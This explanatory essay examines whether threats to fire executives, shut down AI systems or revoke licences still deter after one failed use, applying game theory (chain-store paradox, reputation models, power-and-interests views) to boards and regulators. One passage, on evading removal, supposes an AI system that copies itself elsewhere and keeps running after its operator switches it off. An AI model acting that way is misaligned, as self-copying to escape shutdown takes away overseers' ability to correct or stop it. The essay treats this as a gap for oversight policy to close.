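# Can a threat to fire, shut down or revoke a licence still deter after one failed use?

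## What removal and shutdown threats are, and what counts as a failed use

A removal threat is a standing warning that anyone who breaks the rules will lose a post, a product or permission to operate. People who oversee artificial intelligence can make several threats of this kind. A company's board can fire its chief executive. An operator can shut down an AI system, and a government can order a developer to do so. A regulator can revoke the licence that a company needs to sell or export a model. Overseers seldom use these powers, so one failed attempt may be most of what anyone knows about how a power works in practice.

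The overseer is whoever holds the power, such as a board, a regulator, a government or the operator of an AI system. The target is the person, company or AI system that the overseer wants to deter. Some of these powers are old, such as a board's power to fire people, and some exist only in draft. A bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

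### The threat and its use

A threat of removal is distinct from the removal itself, and it works best when the removal never happens. In *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote, "A successful threat is one that is not carried out." For example, a board that frightens its chief executive into candour does not have to fire them. The threat's force therefore depends on what the target expects. Schelling added in *The Art of Commitment* that it need not matter much how badly the punishment would hurt the overseer, so long as the target believes in it.

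Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the target gains 2 from a breach and the overseer loses 5. If the overseer removes the target, the target loses 10 and the overseer loses 3. The target's gain might come from launching a product without the promised safety review, and the overseer's loss of 3 might represent lost staff, legal fees and a falling share price.

| What happens | Target | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
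| The target complies | 0 | 0 |
| The target breaches and stays | +2 | −5 |
| The target breaches and the overseer removes it for good | −8 | −8 |

Let *p* be the target's estimate of the probability that a breach will lead to a lasting removal. A breach is then worth 2 − 10*p* to the target, which is zero at *p* = 0.2, so a target who puts the chance at 20% or more has no reason to breach. In Schelling's general formula, if an unpunished breach is worth 1 and a punished one −*X*, the threat works once the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + *X*). Here the loss from a punished breach (−8) is four times the gain from an unpunished one (+2), so *X* is 4 and the threshold is 20%.

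A severe penalty can deter a target who thinks the overseer probably won't impose it, so a threat can lose much of its credibility and still work. The effect of a failure depends on how likely the target thought the penalty was beforehand. If 20% is enough to deter, a fall from 90% to 40% won't change the target's conduct, but a fall from 25% to 15% will.

It also helps to split *p* into the chance that the overseer tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a target puts each at 50%, the product is 25%, and the target complies. If the target then sees an attempt fail and lowers the second figure to 30%, the product drops to 15%, and a breach is now worth 0.5.

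That calculation assumes the target loses nothing when an attempt fails, which is often wrong. A product that returns to the market after three weeks has still lost three weeks of sales. If a failed attempt makes the target lose 2, the same doubtful target expects to lose 0.5 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2) = 2.2 from a breach that gains only 2, so it keeps complying. A power with a poor record of lasting removals may therefore still deter if failed attempts also harm the target.

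In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the game theorist Roger Myerson (2018) measures a threat's deterrent value as the probability of punishment after a breach minus the probability of punishment without one. A target who sees a 15% chance of losing everything even while behaving well will comply only if a breach would raise that chance to at least 35%. An effective threat therefore includes assurance, the target's confidence that the overseer will spare it if it complies. An overseer who fires people erratically may look fearsome but deter very little, because complying does little to protect them.

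A failed use is an attempt to carry out the threat that the overseer reverses or abandons, that somebody else blocks, or that the target evades. A threat can fail to deter without a failed use. Schelling lists several ordinary reasons why a threat might not deter: the threatener has misjudged what the other side wants, or has not communicated the threat, or the other side cannot comply. A target who stood to gain 12 from a breach would go ahead even if removal were certain. If the overseer then removed that target and the removal held, the threat would have failed to deter but would have been carried out successfully, and later targets would have no reason to doubt it.

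### Why an overseer would carry out a costly threat

So far *p* has been whatever the target believes, but a shrewd target will work it out from the overseer's column of the table. Once the breach has happened, the overseer has already lost 5, and removing the target would raise the loss to 8. If the two sides will never meet again and nobody else is watching, the overseer does better by leaving the target in place. The target can see this, so it puts *p* at zero and breaches. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) calls this the biggest problem with threats and promises, because carrying them out hurts the party that made them, which may have no incentive to follow through.

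Game theorists rule out such a threat by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium in the usual way, as a set of plans in which each party's plan is the best available to it, given the others' plans. "I will remove you if you breach" and "then I will comply" meet this definition, but only because the overseer never has to carry out the removal. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no party may want to depart from its plan at any point, including after someone has broken the rules. The overseer would want to depart from its plan as soon as the breach occurred, so the threat is not credible in this sense.

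A threat that isn't credible in a single encounter can become credible if the encounter is repeated. In a repeated game, players face the same kind of choice again and again, so they can respond later to what others do now. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff one period ahead is worth now. With a factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 next year weighs as much as a loss of 9 now. A constant chance that the relationship will end has much the same effect as a lower discount factor, so a director who expects to leave the board soon gives less weight to future payoffs, as an impatient director would.

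The simplest plan for a repeated game is the trigger strategy, in which players cooperate until someone cheats and then punish. A grim trigger punishes for ever. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an example in which two players each earn 5 a period while they cooperate. A player who cheats earns 10 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating for ever is worth 5/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the discount factor, and this equals 10 when *δ* is 0.5. Players with a higher *δ*, who are more patient, do not cheat. The punishment is also credible, because once both players are punishing, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

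An overseer who expects to deal with other targets later has a reason to carry out a threat that would not be worth carrying out in a one-off case. Removing one offender may be worth a loss of 3 today if it persuades later targets not to commit breaches that would each cause a loss of 5. A removal usually ends the relationship with the offender, so most of its value comes from deterring others, such as the next chief executive, rival companies or the developer's other models. Myerson makes the same point about nations, whose reputations exist only in the opinion of others.

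It is hard to predict what those onlookers will conclude from a failure. Rasmusen explains that when players are patient enough, almost any pattern of conduct can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a result game theorists call the folk theorem. So there can be one equilibrium in which a single failure ruins a threat and another in which players ignore the failure. Myerson, following Schelling, argues that anything in a game's history that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead the players to expect it, and so to play it. A conspicuous failed removal could well have this effect, but which equilibrium it draws attention to may depend on how the removal failed.

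### Four ways for a use to fail

The overseer may itself reverse the removal, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023 when it took back Sam Altman days after firing him as chief executive. A reversal raises doubts about the overseer's will, which affects both parts of *p*: whether it would try again, and whether it would hold out if it did. How much the threat weakens depends heavily on the reason for the reversal. If a board reinstates an executive because the accusation proved false, the decision doesn't show how it would treat a guilty one, and it probably makes the board's assurance to the innocent more credible. Reinstating someone because the company could not run without them gives other indispensable executives reason to doubt the threat, but replaceable ones learn very little from it.

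A court or a higher authority may block the removal. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the US government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and would let the company challenge that decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If a company won such a challenge, the agency would still have shown that it was willing to act, and it might be just as likely to try again. But its next attempt would be less likely to succeed, and how much less would depend on the ruling. A ruling that the agency never had the power would do more harm than one that faulted its procedure, because the agency could correct the procedure before the next case but could not give itself the power.

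A failed use can also involve both reversal and outside pressure. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive in November 2026, apparently at President Trump's request, days after rejecting an offer to return.

The target may evade the removal. A company can move the banned service to another country, a dismissed executive can keep control through allies, and an AI system that has copied itself elsewhere can go on running after its operator switches off the original. In these cases the overseer was willing to carry out the threat but could not fully enforce it, so the lesson applies mainly to targets with the same escape route. This is also the kind of failure that engineering or legislation can most directly fix. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the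 July 2026 shutdown bill because no law guarantees that developers can switch off a system that has escaped human control, Roll Call reported.

The overseer may also abandon the attempt because it is losing too much. A board that expected to lose 3 finds, halfway through, that it is losing 9, and stops. This may be the most damaging kind of failure, because it shows everyone how much the overseer loses by carrying out the threat. If the next removal would cause a similar loss, later targets can predict the outcome without judging the overseer's character. If the loss came from something temporary, such as a product launch in the same week, they would be wrong to generalise.

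Outsiders often cannot tell which of these they have seen, or whether a failure occurred at all. On 12 June 2026, after researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. This was the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company that exporting the models no longer required a licence.

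Judging by its letter, the department probably did not back down. It credited Anthropic with having taken steps, in coordination with the government, to address the risks, according to Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. A removal that ends because the target has complied is not a failed use. Slantchev distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them act, and recommends that a threatener seeking to compel impose something unpleasant and promise to lift it on compliance. The June order fits that description of compellence fairly well, and lifting it kept the promise. But Anthropic had called the safeguard problem narrow and said that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, as Greenberg Traurig notes. A rival developer who believed that account might reasonably have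 seen the lifting of the order after 18 days as a retreat from a weak case.

### Five views of what a failure does

Five views compete over how much a failed use should change what targets expect.

- One failure destroys the threat, because every later target takes it as proof that the overseer will not enforce; game theorists study this reasoning through a chain store that faces one new rival after another.
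- Only present power and interests count, so a sensible target asks what the overseer can do and wants to do now, and ignores the record.
- A threat is empty from the start if both sides gain by forgiving, since parties who can talk after a breach may agree to overlook it, and a target who foresees this need not comply, a difficulty that Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, sets out.
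- Smaller penalties that the overseer can afford to repeat keep a threat alive, because one lapse is then a single entry in a long record.
- The overseer must give up the choice to forgive, for instance by handing the decision to an agent with less reason to back down or to a rule that takes effect automatically.

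## The view that one failure destroys the threat

The case for this view rests on reputation for resolve, which is what others infer from an overseer's past conduct about whether it is committed. A committed overseer prefers enforcing to backing down, whatever the immediate consequences. Probably few real overseers are like that, but a target can't easily tell which ones are. A target can therefore believe that a regulator might be committed until the first time it backs down, which apparently shows everyone watching that it isn't.

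### Why one threat depends on another

Schelling argued in the 1960s that the United States had to defend places it cared little about because its threats were interdependent. If it did not respond in one place, the Soviet Union would not believe that it would respond in another. By "loss of face" he meant that Soviet leaders would stop expecting the United States to do what it said, not that its pride would be hurt. In the extreme case, if the United States gave up California, it could not convince anyone that it would fight for Oregon or Florida. If it then fought over Texas, the Soviet Union could fairly complain that it had more or less been led to believe that Texas was available too.

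The idea is much older than the Cold War. Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) traces it to Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos that Athens's subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness. Machiavelli warned that a ruler who yields to a threat to avoid war will usually face further demands.

Similarly, if a regulator revokes one AI company's licence and then restores it under pressure, how far this weakens its threats to other licence holders depends on what they thought the regulator had promised. According to Schelling, the Berlin Wall embarrassed the United States because some people had expected the country to act, and the embarrassment would have been smaller if it had never seemed obliged to. In the same way, a board that has never threatened to fire anyone over launch dates loses very little credibility by tolerating a rushed launch.

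### The chain-store paradox

Schelling's argument was informal, and an early attempt to model it precisely produced a result that conflicted with it. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, a working paper published in a journal in 1978, Selten (1974) imagined a chain store with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. Fighting the first few rivals seems the obvious way to frighten off the rest.

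Suppose a regulator's emergency power to withdraw AI models lapses on a fixed date. Before then, three developers will each have one chance, in turn, to commit a breach, with the payoffs in the earlier table. When the third developer's turn comes, there is no later developer to deter, so the regulator faces the same choice as in the one-off case, where removal only adds 3 to its loss. The third developer therefore breaches.

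When the regulator deals with the second developer, it knows that the third will breach whatever happens, so enforcing against the second would cost 3 and deter nobody. The second developer therefore breaches as well, and so does the first, for the same reason. The argument works the same way with 20 developers or a thousand. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out the odd consequence that even if the chain has somehow fought every rival so far, the next rival should still expect it to give way, because on this logic past conduct is no guide to future conduct.

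So a failed use could not destroy the threat, because the threat would not have existed in the first place. Selten found this disagreement between game theory and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought a theory of limited rationality would be needed to explain what people do.

The argument depends on there being a last round. Rasmusen points out that if a game has a constant chance of ending each period, there is never a last round to reason back from, and threats can work. If the game might end at any time but will certainly be over by a known date, players can reason back from that date, and the threat still fails. A regulator that Congress might abolish in any year is therefore better placed to deter than one whose powers are certain to lapse by 2030, even if the first is likely to disappear sooner.

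Milgrom and Roberts show that when the game has no last round, one equilibrium is very close to what Schelling described. The chain would fight any rival that entered, so none does, and if the chain gives way once, all later rivals enter. With the running numbers, this requires the overseer's discount factor to be at least 0.375, where saving 5 in every later round exactly makes up for losing an extra 3 today. But the folk theorem also applies here, so this is one of many equilibria. In another, the chain lets in, say, every tenth rival, and the other nine draw no conclusion from it.

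### How a small doubt restores the threat

A stronger argument for the view came in 1982, when Kreps and Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts answered Selten. Both pairs kept the last round but dropped the assumption that every rival is certain that fighting hurts the chain. Rosenthal had argued a year earlier that players should assign probabilities to each other's moves, and Kreps and Wilson credit that work with tracing the paradox to Selten's assumption of complete information.

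Kreps and Wilson suppose a small chance that the chain prefers fighting. Milgrom and Roberts suppose a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone, perhaps because it has bound itself in advance, or because a firm is a group whose joint decisions need not follow any single set of interests. The group explanation fits a company board rather well. Applied to an overseer, both assumptions mean there is a small chance that it is committed to carrying out its threat.

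The running example meets the conditions of Kreps and Wilson's main result. In their model, the target gains *b* from an unpunished breach and loses 1 − *b* from a punished one, where *b* is between 0 and 1. Dividing the target's payoffs in the example by 10 gives *b* = 0.2. The overseer gets *a* when the target complies, 0 for letting a breach pass and −1 for enforcing, and *a* must be greater than 1. Adding 5 to each of the overseer's payoffs in the example and dividing by 3 gives *a* = 5/3. This means that, compared with letting a breach pass, the overseer gains more from one target's compliance (5) than it loses by carrying out one removal (3).

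An uncommitted overseer won't enforce against the last target, so that target faces removal only if the overseer is committed. It complies if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the overseer is committed.

With two targets left, an uncommitted overseer has a reason to bluff, because a removal now may persuade the last target that it is committed. It can't bluff every time, because the last target would then learn nothing from a removal, and a doubtful target would stay doubtful. If it never bluffed, a single removal would prove commitment, and the overseer would find bluffing irresistible. It therefore bluffs just often enough that, after a removal, the last target puts the chance of commitment at exactly 20%. By Bayes' rule, that chance is the starting belief in commitment divided by the overall probability of removal. The probability of removal must therefore be five times the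 starting belief, so a starting belief of 4% is enough to produce the 20% chance of removal that deters.

The same reasoning applies with three targets left. A removal now has to raise the belief to 4%, so the overall probability of removal is 25 times the starting belief. A starting belief of 0.8% is enough, because it makes that probability 20%. In general, the belief needed with *n* targets left is 0.2 to the power *n*.

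| Targets left | Belief needed that the overseer is committed | Chance that an uncommitted overseer enforces at that belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 19.9% |

Almost all the deterrence in the lower rows comes from overseers who are only pretending. Pretending is worthwhile for them because a target whose belief is exactly at the threshold complies 60% of the time. An overseer that removes a target loses an extra 3 now but has a 0.6 probability of avoiding a loss of 5, so its expected saving is also 3.

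Suppose there are 20 targets and each starts with a 1% belief that the overseer is committed. While four or more remain, even an uncommitted overseer would certainly enforce, so nobody breaches. With three left, a target that breaches has a 25% chance of being removed, which is still enough to make it comply. With two left, the chance is only 5%, so the nineteenth target breaches, and an uncommitted overseer almost always lets the breach go unpunished. The twentieth then breaches as well, but the initial 1% belief has deterred the first 18 targets without any removals.

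In an example from Kreps and Wilson, it takes a 50% chance of a fight to deter a rival. Even if rivals see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is bound to fight, they stay out as long as more than ten of them remain. Milgrom and Roberts instead calculate the most challenges a chain will face if it always fights. If a 25% chance of a fight is enough to deter any rival, and rivals initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is bound to fight, it will face at most four challenges, however many rivals there are. If they initially see a one-in-a-billion chance, it will face at most 14.

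### What one back-down gives away

In these models a committed overseer never backs down, so backing down once proves that the overseer is uncommitted. The remaining targets then assign zero probability to the overseer being committed, so Selten's argument applies and they all breach.

Failing to enforce once can lead to large losses. Suppose the first of the 20 targets breaches by mistake. An uncommitted overseer who lets it pass loses 5, and then 5 more from each of the other 19, or 100 altogether. If it enforces, it loses 8 now, the next 17 targets comply, and it can expect to lose about 10 on the last two, for a total of about 18. Backing down therefore loses about 82 more than enforcing, because it saves 3 on the first target but adds about 85 to the losses on the rest.

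The threat works so well because a single failure would destroy it. If onlookers readily forgave an overseer for backing down, an uncommitted overseer would have less reason to enforce, and targets would know it. Kreps and Wilson admit that their model favours a strong reputation effect by making reputation easy to destroy, and they write that "the power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility."

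The collapse to zero is partly an assumption, though. While many targets remain, nobody expects any overseer to back down, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event that had zero probability. Kreps and Wilson chose to treat a back-down as proof of weakness, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. In one of their examples, the probability that targets assign to the overseer being committed only has to fall below one in 16. If it stayed above that, an uncommitted overseer would rather give way. They also assume that an exposed overseer who later enforces gets no credit for it, but note that the equilibrium would survive if the next target became undecided again. So the model requires a back-down to damage the overseer's reputation seriously, but not permanently.

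How many people know about the failure also matters. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, a rival is certain that the chain would lose by fighting, and the chain may even know that the rival is certain. The rival still stays out, because the chain isn't sure what the next rival knows and would fight to keep it guessing. A threat can therefore still deter people who privately doubt it. A public reversal is worse than a quiet one, since it leaves every target certain that the others have seen it too. A board that quietly drops a plan to dismiss its chief executive may keep its reputation with everyone except the chief executive, whom it most needs to deter.

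An overseer that seldom expects to use a power has less reason to protect its reputation for using it. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it again sooner and more often. With the running numbers, an uncommitted overseer whose discount factor is below 0.375 backs down at the first breach. Each target is then deterred only if it sees at least a 20% chance that the overseer is committed, however many other targets are still to come. A regulator with dozens of licence holders has good reason to bluff. A board that expects to hire only one more chief executive in the next ten years has hardly any, so its threat depends much more on whether it is committed.

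The target may also have a reputation to build. Kreps and Wilson analyse a long contest in which each side suspects that the other will never give in, such as one where a company loses one model at a time to the same regulator and keeps launching new ones in breach of the rules. With the running numbers, and many rounds with small stakes, a 1% chance that the regulator will never give in balances a 50% chance that the company never will. If the company's chance is below 50%, the company is the side that may give in at the start. The regulator has this advantage because it loses 3 per round of fighting in the hope of gaining 5 per round afterwards, while the company loses 8 in the hope of gaining 2.

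The most serious objection to the 1982 models on their own terms is that they let the overseer fight as often as it likes. Treisman adds a limit on resources. If fighting one challenger would leave too little to fight the next, even a resolute state may let the first one go. Onlookers then learn nothing about its resolve, since an irresolute state would have done the same. Treisman argues that selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, and that Habsburg Spain hastened its own decline by fighting for its reputation no matter what resources it took. Machiavelli also saw this, and said his advice not to yield applied only to a ruler with a single enemy. A regulator with a small legal team might sensibly drop a weak case to keep its lawyers free for a stronger one, and developers who knew how many lawyers it had would have no reason to think it soft.

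### When committed overseers fail too

Even a committed overseer can try to carry out the threat and fail, because a court blocks the attempt or the target evades it. A failure is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the overseer is uncommitted.

Suppose the target thinks that one overseer in three is committed. A committed overseer makes a removal last half the time. An uncommitted one does so a tenth of the time, perhaps because it occasionally bluffs and nobody resists. Before any use of the power, the target expects a breach to lead to a lasting removal with probability

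1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 23%.

That is above the 20% threshold, so the target complies. Then another target breaches and the removal doesn't last. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting chance of each kind of overseer by the chance that this kind would fail, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

| | Committed | Uncommitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before the failure | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
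| Chance that this kind of overseer fails | 50% | 90% | |
| The two multiplied together | 16.7% | 60% | 76.7% |
| Chance after the failure | 21.7% | 78.3% | 100% |

The chance that the overseer is committed has fallen from 33% to 22%. The next target therefore expects a lasting removal with probability

0.217 × 0.5 + 0.783 × 0.1 = 19%.

A breach was worth −0.33 to the target before the failure and is worth +0.13 now, so the next target breaches. One failure has stopped the threat from deterring, but only because it was barely a deterrent before. If each failed attempt also made the target lose 2, as in the earlier example, a committed overseer's failed attempts would add 0.22 to the expected loss from a breach, enough to make a breach unattractive again.

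The threat would also survive if the target started with a stronger belief that the overseer is committed. To expect lasting removal 20% of the time, the target must believe there is at least a 25% chance that the overseer is committed. Each failure multiplies the odds of commitment by 5/9, the ratio of a committed overseer's failure rate to an uncommitted one's. The belief must therefore start at 37.5% or higher to remain at least 25% after one failure, and at about 52% or higher to do so after two in a row. If it starts at 90%, the overseer can fail five times in a row and still deter.

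These figures assume that even a committed overseer fails half the time. If a committed overseer instead makes removals last 95% of the time, and nothing else changes, the target starts out expecting a lasting removal with probability 38%, a much stronger threat than before. After one failure, though, the chance that the overseer is committed drops from 33% to under 3%, and the expected probability of a lasting removal falls to 12%. A failure weakens the threat much more when a committed overseer would almost never fail, and this comes close to Kreps and Wilson's result. By the same reasoning, a new and legally untested power, which even a committed overseer might fail to use, should lose less from a failure than an old and reliable one.

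The damage is also easier to repair than in the 1982 models, at least if targets reason in this way. In the original example, a lasting removal multiplies the odds of commitment by five, which more than makes up for two failures. The overseer may soon have an opportunity, since at 19% the next target breaches. If the overseer then makes that removal last, the belief that it is committed rises from 22% to 58%, well above its starting level of 33%.

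## The view that only present power and interests count

In the previous calculation, the overseer had to wait for another breach before it could restore its threat with a removal that lasted. If the political scientist Daryl Press is right, it may not have to wait, because targets judge a threat by whether the overseer could remove them now and would want to, rather than by its record.

### Press on power and interests

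In a doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press compared two hypotheses about why threats are believed. The reputation hypothesis is that a country's future enemies will judge its threats by how it acts now. The power/interests hypothesis is that enemies believe a threat if it serves an important interest and the country has the power to carry it out. Press favoured the second after studying crises between the Soviet Union and the West, and defended it again in a book, *Calculating Credibility* (2005).

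In the running example, interests mostly determine whether the overseer tries to remove the target, and power determines whether the attempt succeeds. Carrying out the threat would only add to the overseer's loss, so on Press's view the threat was weak before anyone tested it.

Now suppose that an offender who keeps the job will do another 4 of damage. By removing the offender, the overseer would lose 3 but avoid losing 4, so it would want to do so even if no other target were watching. A target who knows this should expect removal, even if the overseer backed down last year.

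Press's view also suggests that when one failure seems to have ruined a threat, the failure and the later disobedience may have the same cause. Suppose a board backs down from a threat to fire its chief executive in March, and the chief executive ignores its rules in June. The board may have backed down because it couldn't do without the chief executive, who may have ignored the rules for the same reason. If so, the threat would have been just as weak if the board had never tried to use it.

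### Mercer on character and circumstances

Jonathan Mercer also doubts that backing down ruins a threat, but for a psychological reason. Press's observers pay little attention to the record, whereas Mercer's try to explain what they saw. In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Mercer drew on social psychology to argue that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances.

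When an adversary retreats, observers are pleased, so they attribute the retreat to the circumstances and don't expect another when circumstances differ. When an adversary stands firm, observers are displeased and decide that it is stubborn by nature. The pattern reverses with allies, since observers want them to stand firm. As Keren Yarhi-Milo writes in a summary of Mercer's work for Foreign Affairs (2024), leaders are therefore more likely to think their adversaries resolute and their allies weak-willed.

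Suppose a board fires its chief executive for hiding test results, then rehires the executive a week later. The chief executive is delighted and thinks the board had no choice once investors threatened to leave. The employees who reported the hidden results are dismayed and think the board lacks resolve. If Mercer's theory holds for companies as well as states, backing down hurts the board's reputation more among the people who report breaches than among the people it wants to deter. That could still weaken the threat, because the board can't punish breaches unless someone reports them.

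The two theories also disagree about how a successful removal affects later threats. In Press's theory, a lasting removal does not strengthen later threats unless it changes the overseer's power or interests. In Mercer's theory, targets who disliked the removal will expect the board to act the same way again, while employees who wanted it will give the board little credit.

### Letting one case go to deter the next

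Treisman keeps reputation in the chain-store models but adds a limit on resources, which can reverse the usual advice to stand firm.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator orders two developers, A and then B, to pay 3 each towards outside safety testing. If one refuses, the regulator can drop the matter or go to court, which costs each side 1. A strong regulator wins in court and collects the money, while a weak one collects nothing. Both developers think there is an 80% chance that the regulator is strong. But a case against A would exhaust the regulator's lawyers, so even a strong regulator could then collect only 1.5 from B.

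Suppose A refuses to pay.

| | Regulator lets A go | Regulator takes A to court |
|---|---|---|
| Strong regulator's gain from A | 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| What B expects to lose by refusing | 0.8 × (3 + 1) = 3.2 | At most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| B's choice | Pays 3 | Refuses |
| Strong regulator's gain from B | 3 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Strong regulator's total | 3 | 2.5 |

The figure of 2.5 applies if B is certain that the regulator is strong. Even then B refuses, because facing a strong regulator with tired lawyers would cost it less than the 3 it would otherwise pay. Fighting A might prove the regulator's resolve, but by then resolve would no longer be enough to deter B.

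A strong regulator therefore lets A go. A weak one does too, since it would lose 1 by going to court and gain nothing. Because both kinds let A go, B learns nothing about which kind it faces and still puts the chance of a strong regulator at 80%. In the 1982 models, backing down showed that an overseer was not committed, because a committed one would never have backed down. Treisman's strong regulator is the closest equivalent to that committed overseer, since it would gain from fighting either case alone, yet it still gives way to A.

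The result depends on the fight with A draining the regulator's resources. If the regulator could fight A and still collect the full 3 from B, a fight would deter B and leave a strong regulator with 5 instead of 3. A strong regulator would then fight A in court, and letting A go would again make a regulator look weak.

This also works only if the regulator already has a good reputation. With these numbers, B pays only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that the regulator is strong. If the size of the demand is fixed and both sides lose the same amount in a fight, letting A go can't deter B if B puts that chance below 50%. An overseer that has already lost its reputation therefore can't restore it by being selective.

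Treisman adds that an overseer should demand less of those who lose little by fighting. If a court case cost B only 0.5, B would refuse any demand above 2, so the regulator would do better to ask for 2 than to ask for 3 and be refused. This is a problem for anyone who wants the same rules for every company, since the developers with the largest legal departments may find a court case easiest to bear.

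Treisman uses the two empires already mentioned to illustrate the model, not to test it. Britain gave way to the United States over the Venezuelan border in 1895–96. When a French expedition met British forces at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down. Spain's campaigns in Italy, by contrast, drew money away from its forces in the Netherlands. Funding for those forces fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch responded by attacking more.

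Treisman also argues that withdrawing from an intervention damages a government's reputation less when continuing would bring larger losses, because almost any sensible government would withdraw too. This applies to the overseer that gave up a removal because it was losing 9 instead of 3, although its threat stays weak if it would lose as much in the next removal.

### Repairing the power instead of the reputation

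On this view, an overseer that has failed should find and remove whatever stopped it. If a board took back a chief executive because nobody else could run the company, it needs a successor ready. An agency that lost in court because its legal authority was unclear needs the legislature to clarify that authority. If staff threatened to resign or funders to withdraw, the board has to win their support before it tries again, or build up enough reserves to manage without them.

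It matters which obstacle was decisive. Having a successor ready won't help a board whose funders will leave as soon as it acts, and a clearer statute won't stop a company from moving the banned service abroad.

In the Bayesian example, one failure cut the chance that the overseer was committed from 33% to 22%, and the target's expectation of a lasting removal fell to 19%, just below the 20% that deters. Suppose the overseer then removes the obstacle, and a committed overseer can now make a removal last 90% of the time instead of 50%. An uncommitted one still manages it a tenth of the time. The target now expects a lasting removal with probability

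0.217 × 0.9 + 0.783 × 0.1 = 27%.

After the failure, a breach was worth +0.13 to the target. It is now worth −0.74, so the threat deters again, and more strongly than it did before the failure, when the figure was 23%. The overseer's reputation hasn't recovered at all, though, as the target still puts the chance that the overseer is committed at only 22%. A much smaller repair would have been enough, because the threat works again once a committed overseer can succeed 56% of the time.

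The repair may also make an uncommitted overseer willing to enforce, because it loses less by removing the chief executive when a successor is ready. If committed and uncommitted overseers both made removals last 90% of the time, the chief executive would expect a 90% chance of lasting removal whatever they thought of the overseer's character. Reputation would then make no difference, as Press argues.

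However, the repair strengthens deterrence only if the target knows about it. If a board keeps its succession plan confidential, the plan makes removal easier but does not make the threat more frightening.

Another failure also damages the threat's credibility more after a repair, because the target can no longer blame the old obstacle. If committed overseers succeed 90% of the time, a further failure would cut the chance that this one is committed from 22% to 3%, and the expected probability of a lasting removal to 12%. Without the repair, a further failure would have left the chance of commitment at 13%. An overseer should therefore be fairly sure that it has fixed the right thing before announcing the repair.

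### How targets learn about power and interests

The main objection is that a target can't observe interests and power directly, and has to infer them partly from what the overseer has done before. Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, complain that scholars who dismiss reputation rarely explain how adversaries learn a country's interests. They consider the power-and-interests account more incomplete than wrong. Press partly agrees, accepting that if leaders used an adversary's record to judge its interests, that would be evidence that reputation matters.

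The influence of the past may also be hard to see. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, argue that leaders can discuss an opponent's resolve without mentioning its record, even when that record shaped their estimate of it. A chief executive who says "this board doesn't care about safety reviews" is talking about present interests, but may believe it because the board did not punish the last three breaches.

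Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, had little reason to doubt NATO's power in 1998. Yet when the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned him of massive bombing over Kosovo, he replied, "I'm sure that the bombing will be very polite." Harvey and Mitton attribute his confidence partly to NATO's earlier conduct, including a string of missed deadlines and limited air strikes. Milosevic wrongly expected the alliance to give up early, and he eventually capitulated.

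Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), separates the willingness to start a fight from the willingness to bear the losses it brings. On this account, Saddam Hussein believed in 2003 that the United States would attack, but doubted that it would accept the losses needed to overthrow him. A board can have the same problem if everyone believes it would fire a chief executive but nobody believes it would hold out for a week afterwards.

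Press's defenders can reply that if a state's record matters only as evidence about its power and interests, better evidence should replace it. Before invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina's leaders expected Britain to negotiate because of its record over Suez and Rhodesia. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, they discovered that the British did not think of the Falklands as a colony. Argentina would have done better to study Britain's interest in the islands than its conduct elsewhere.

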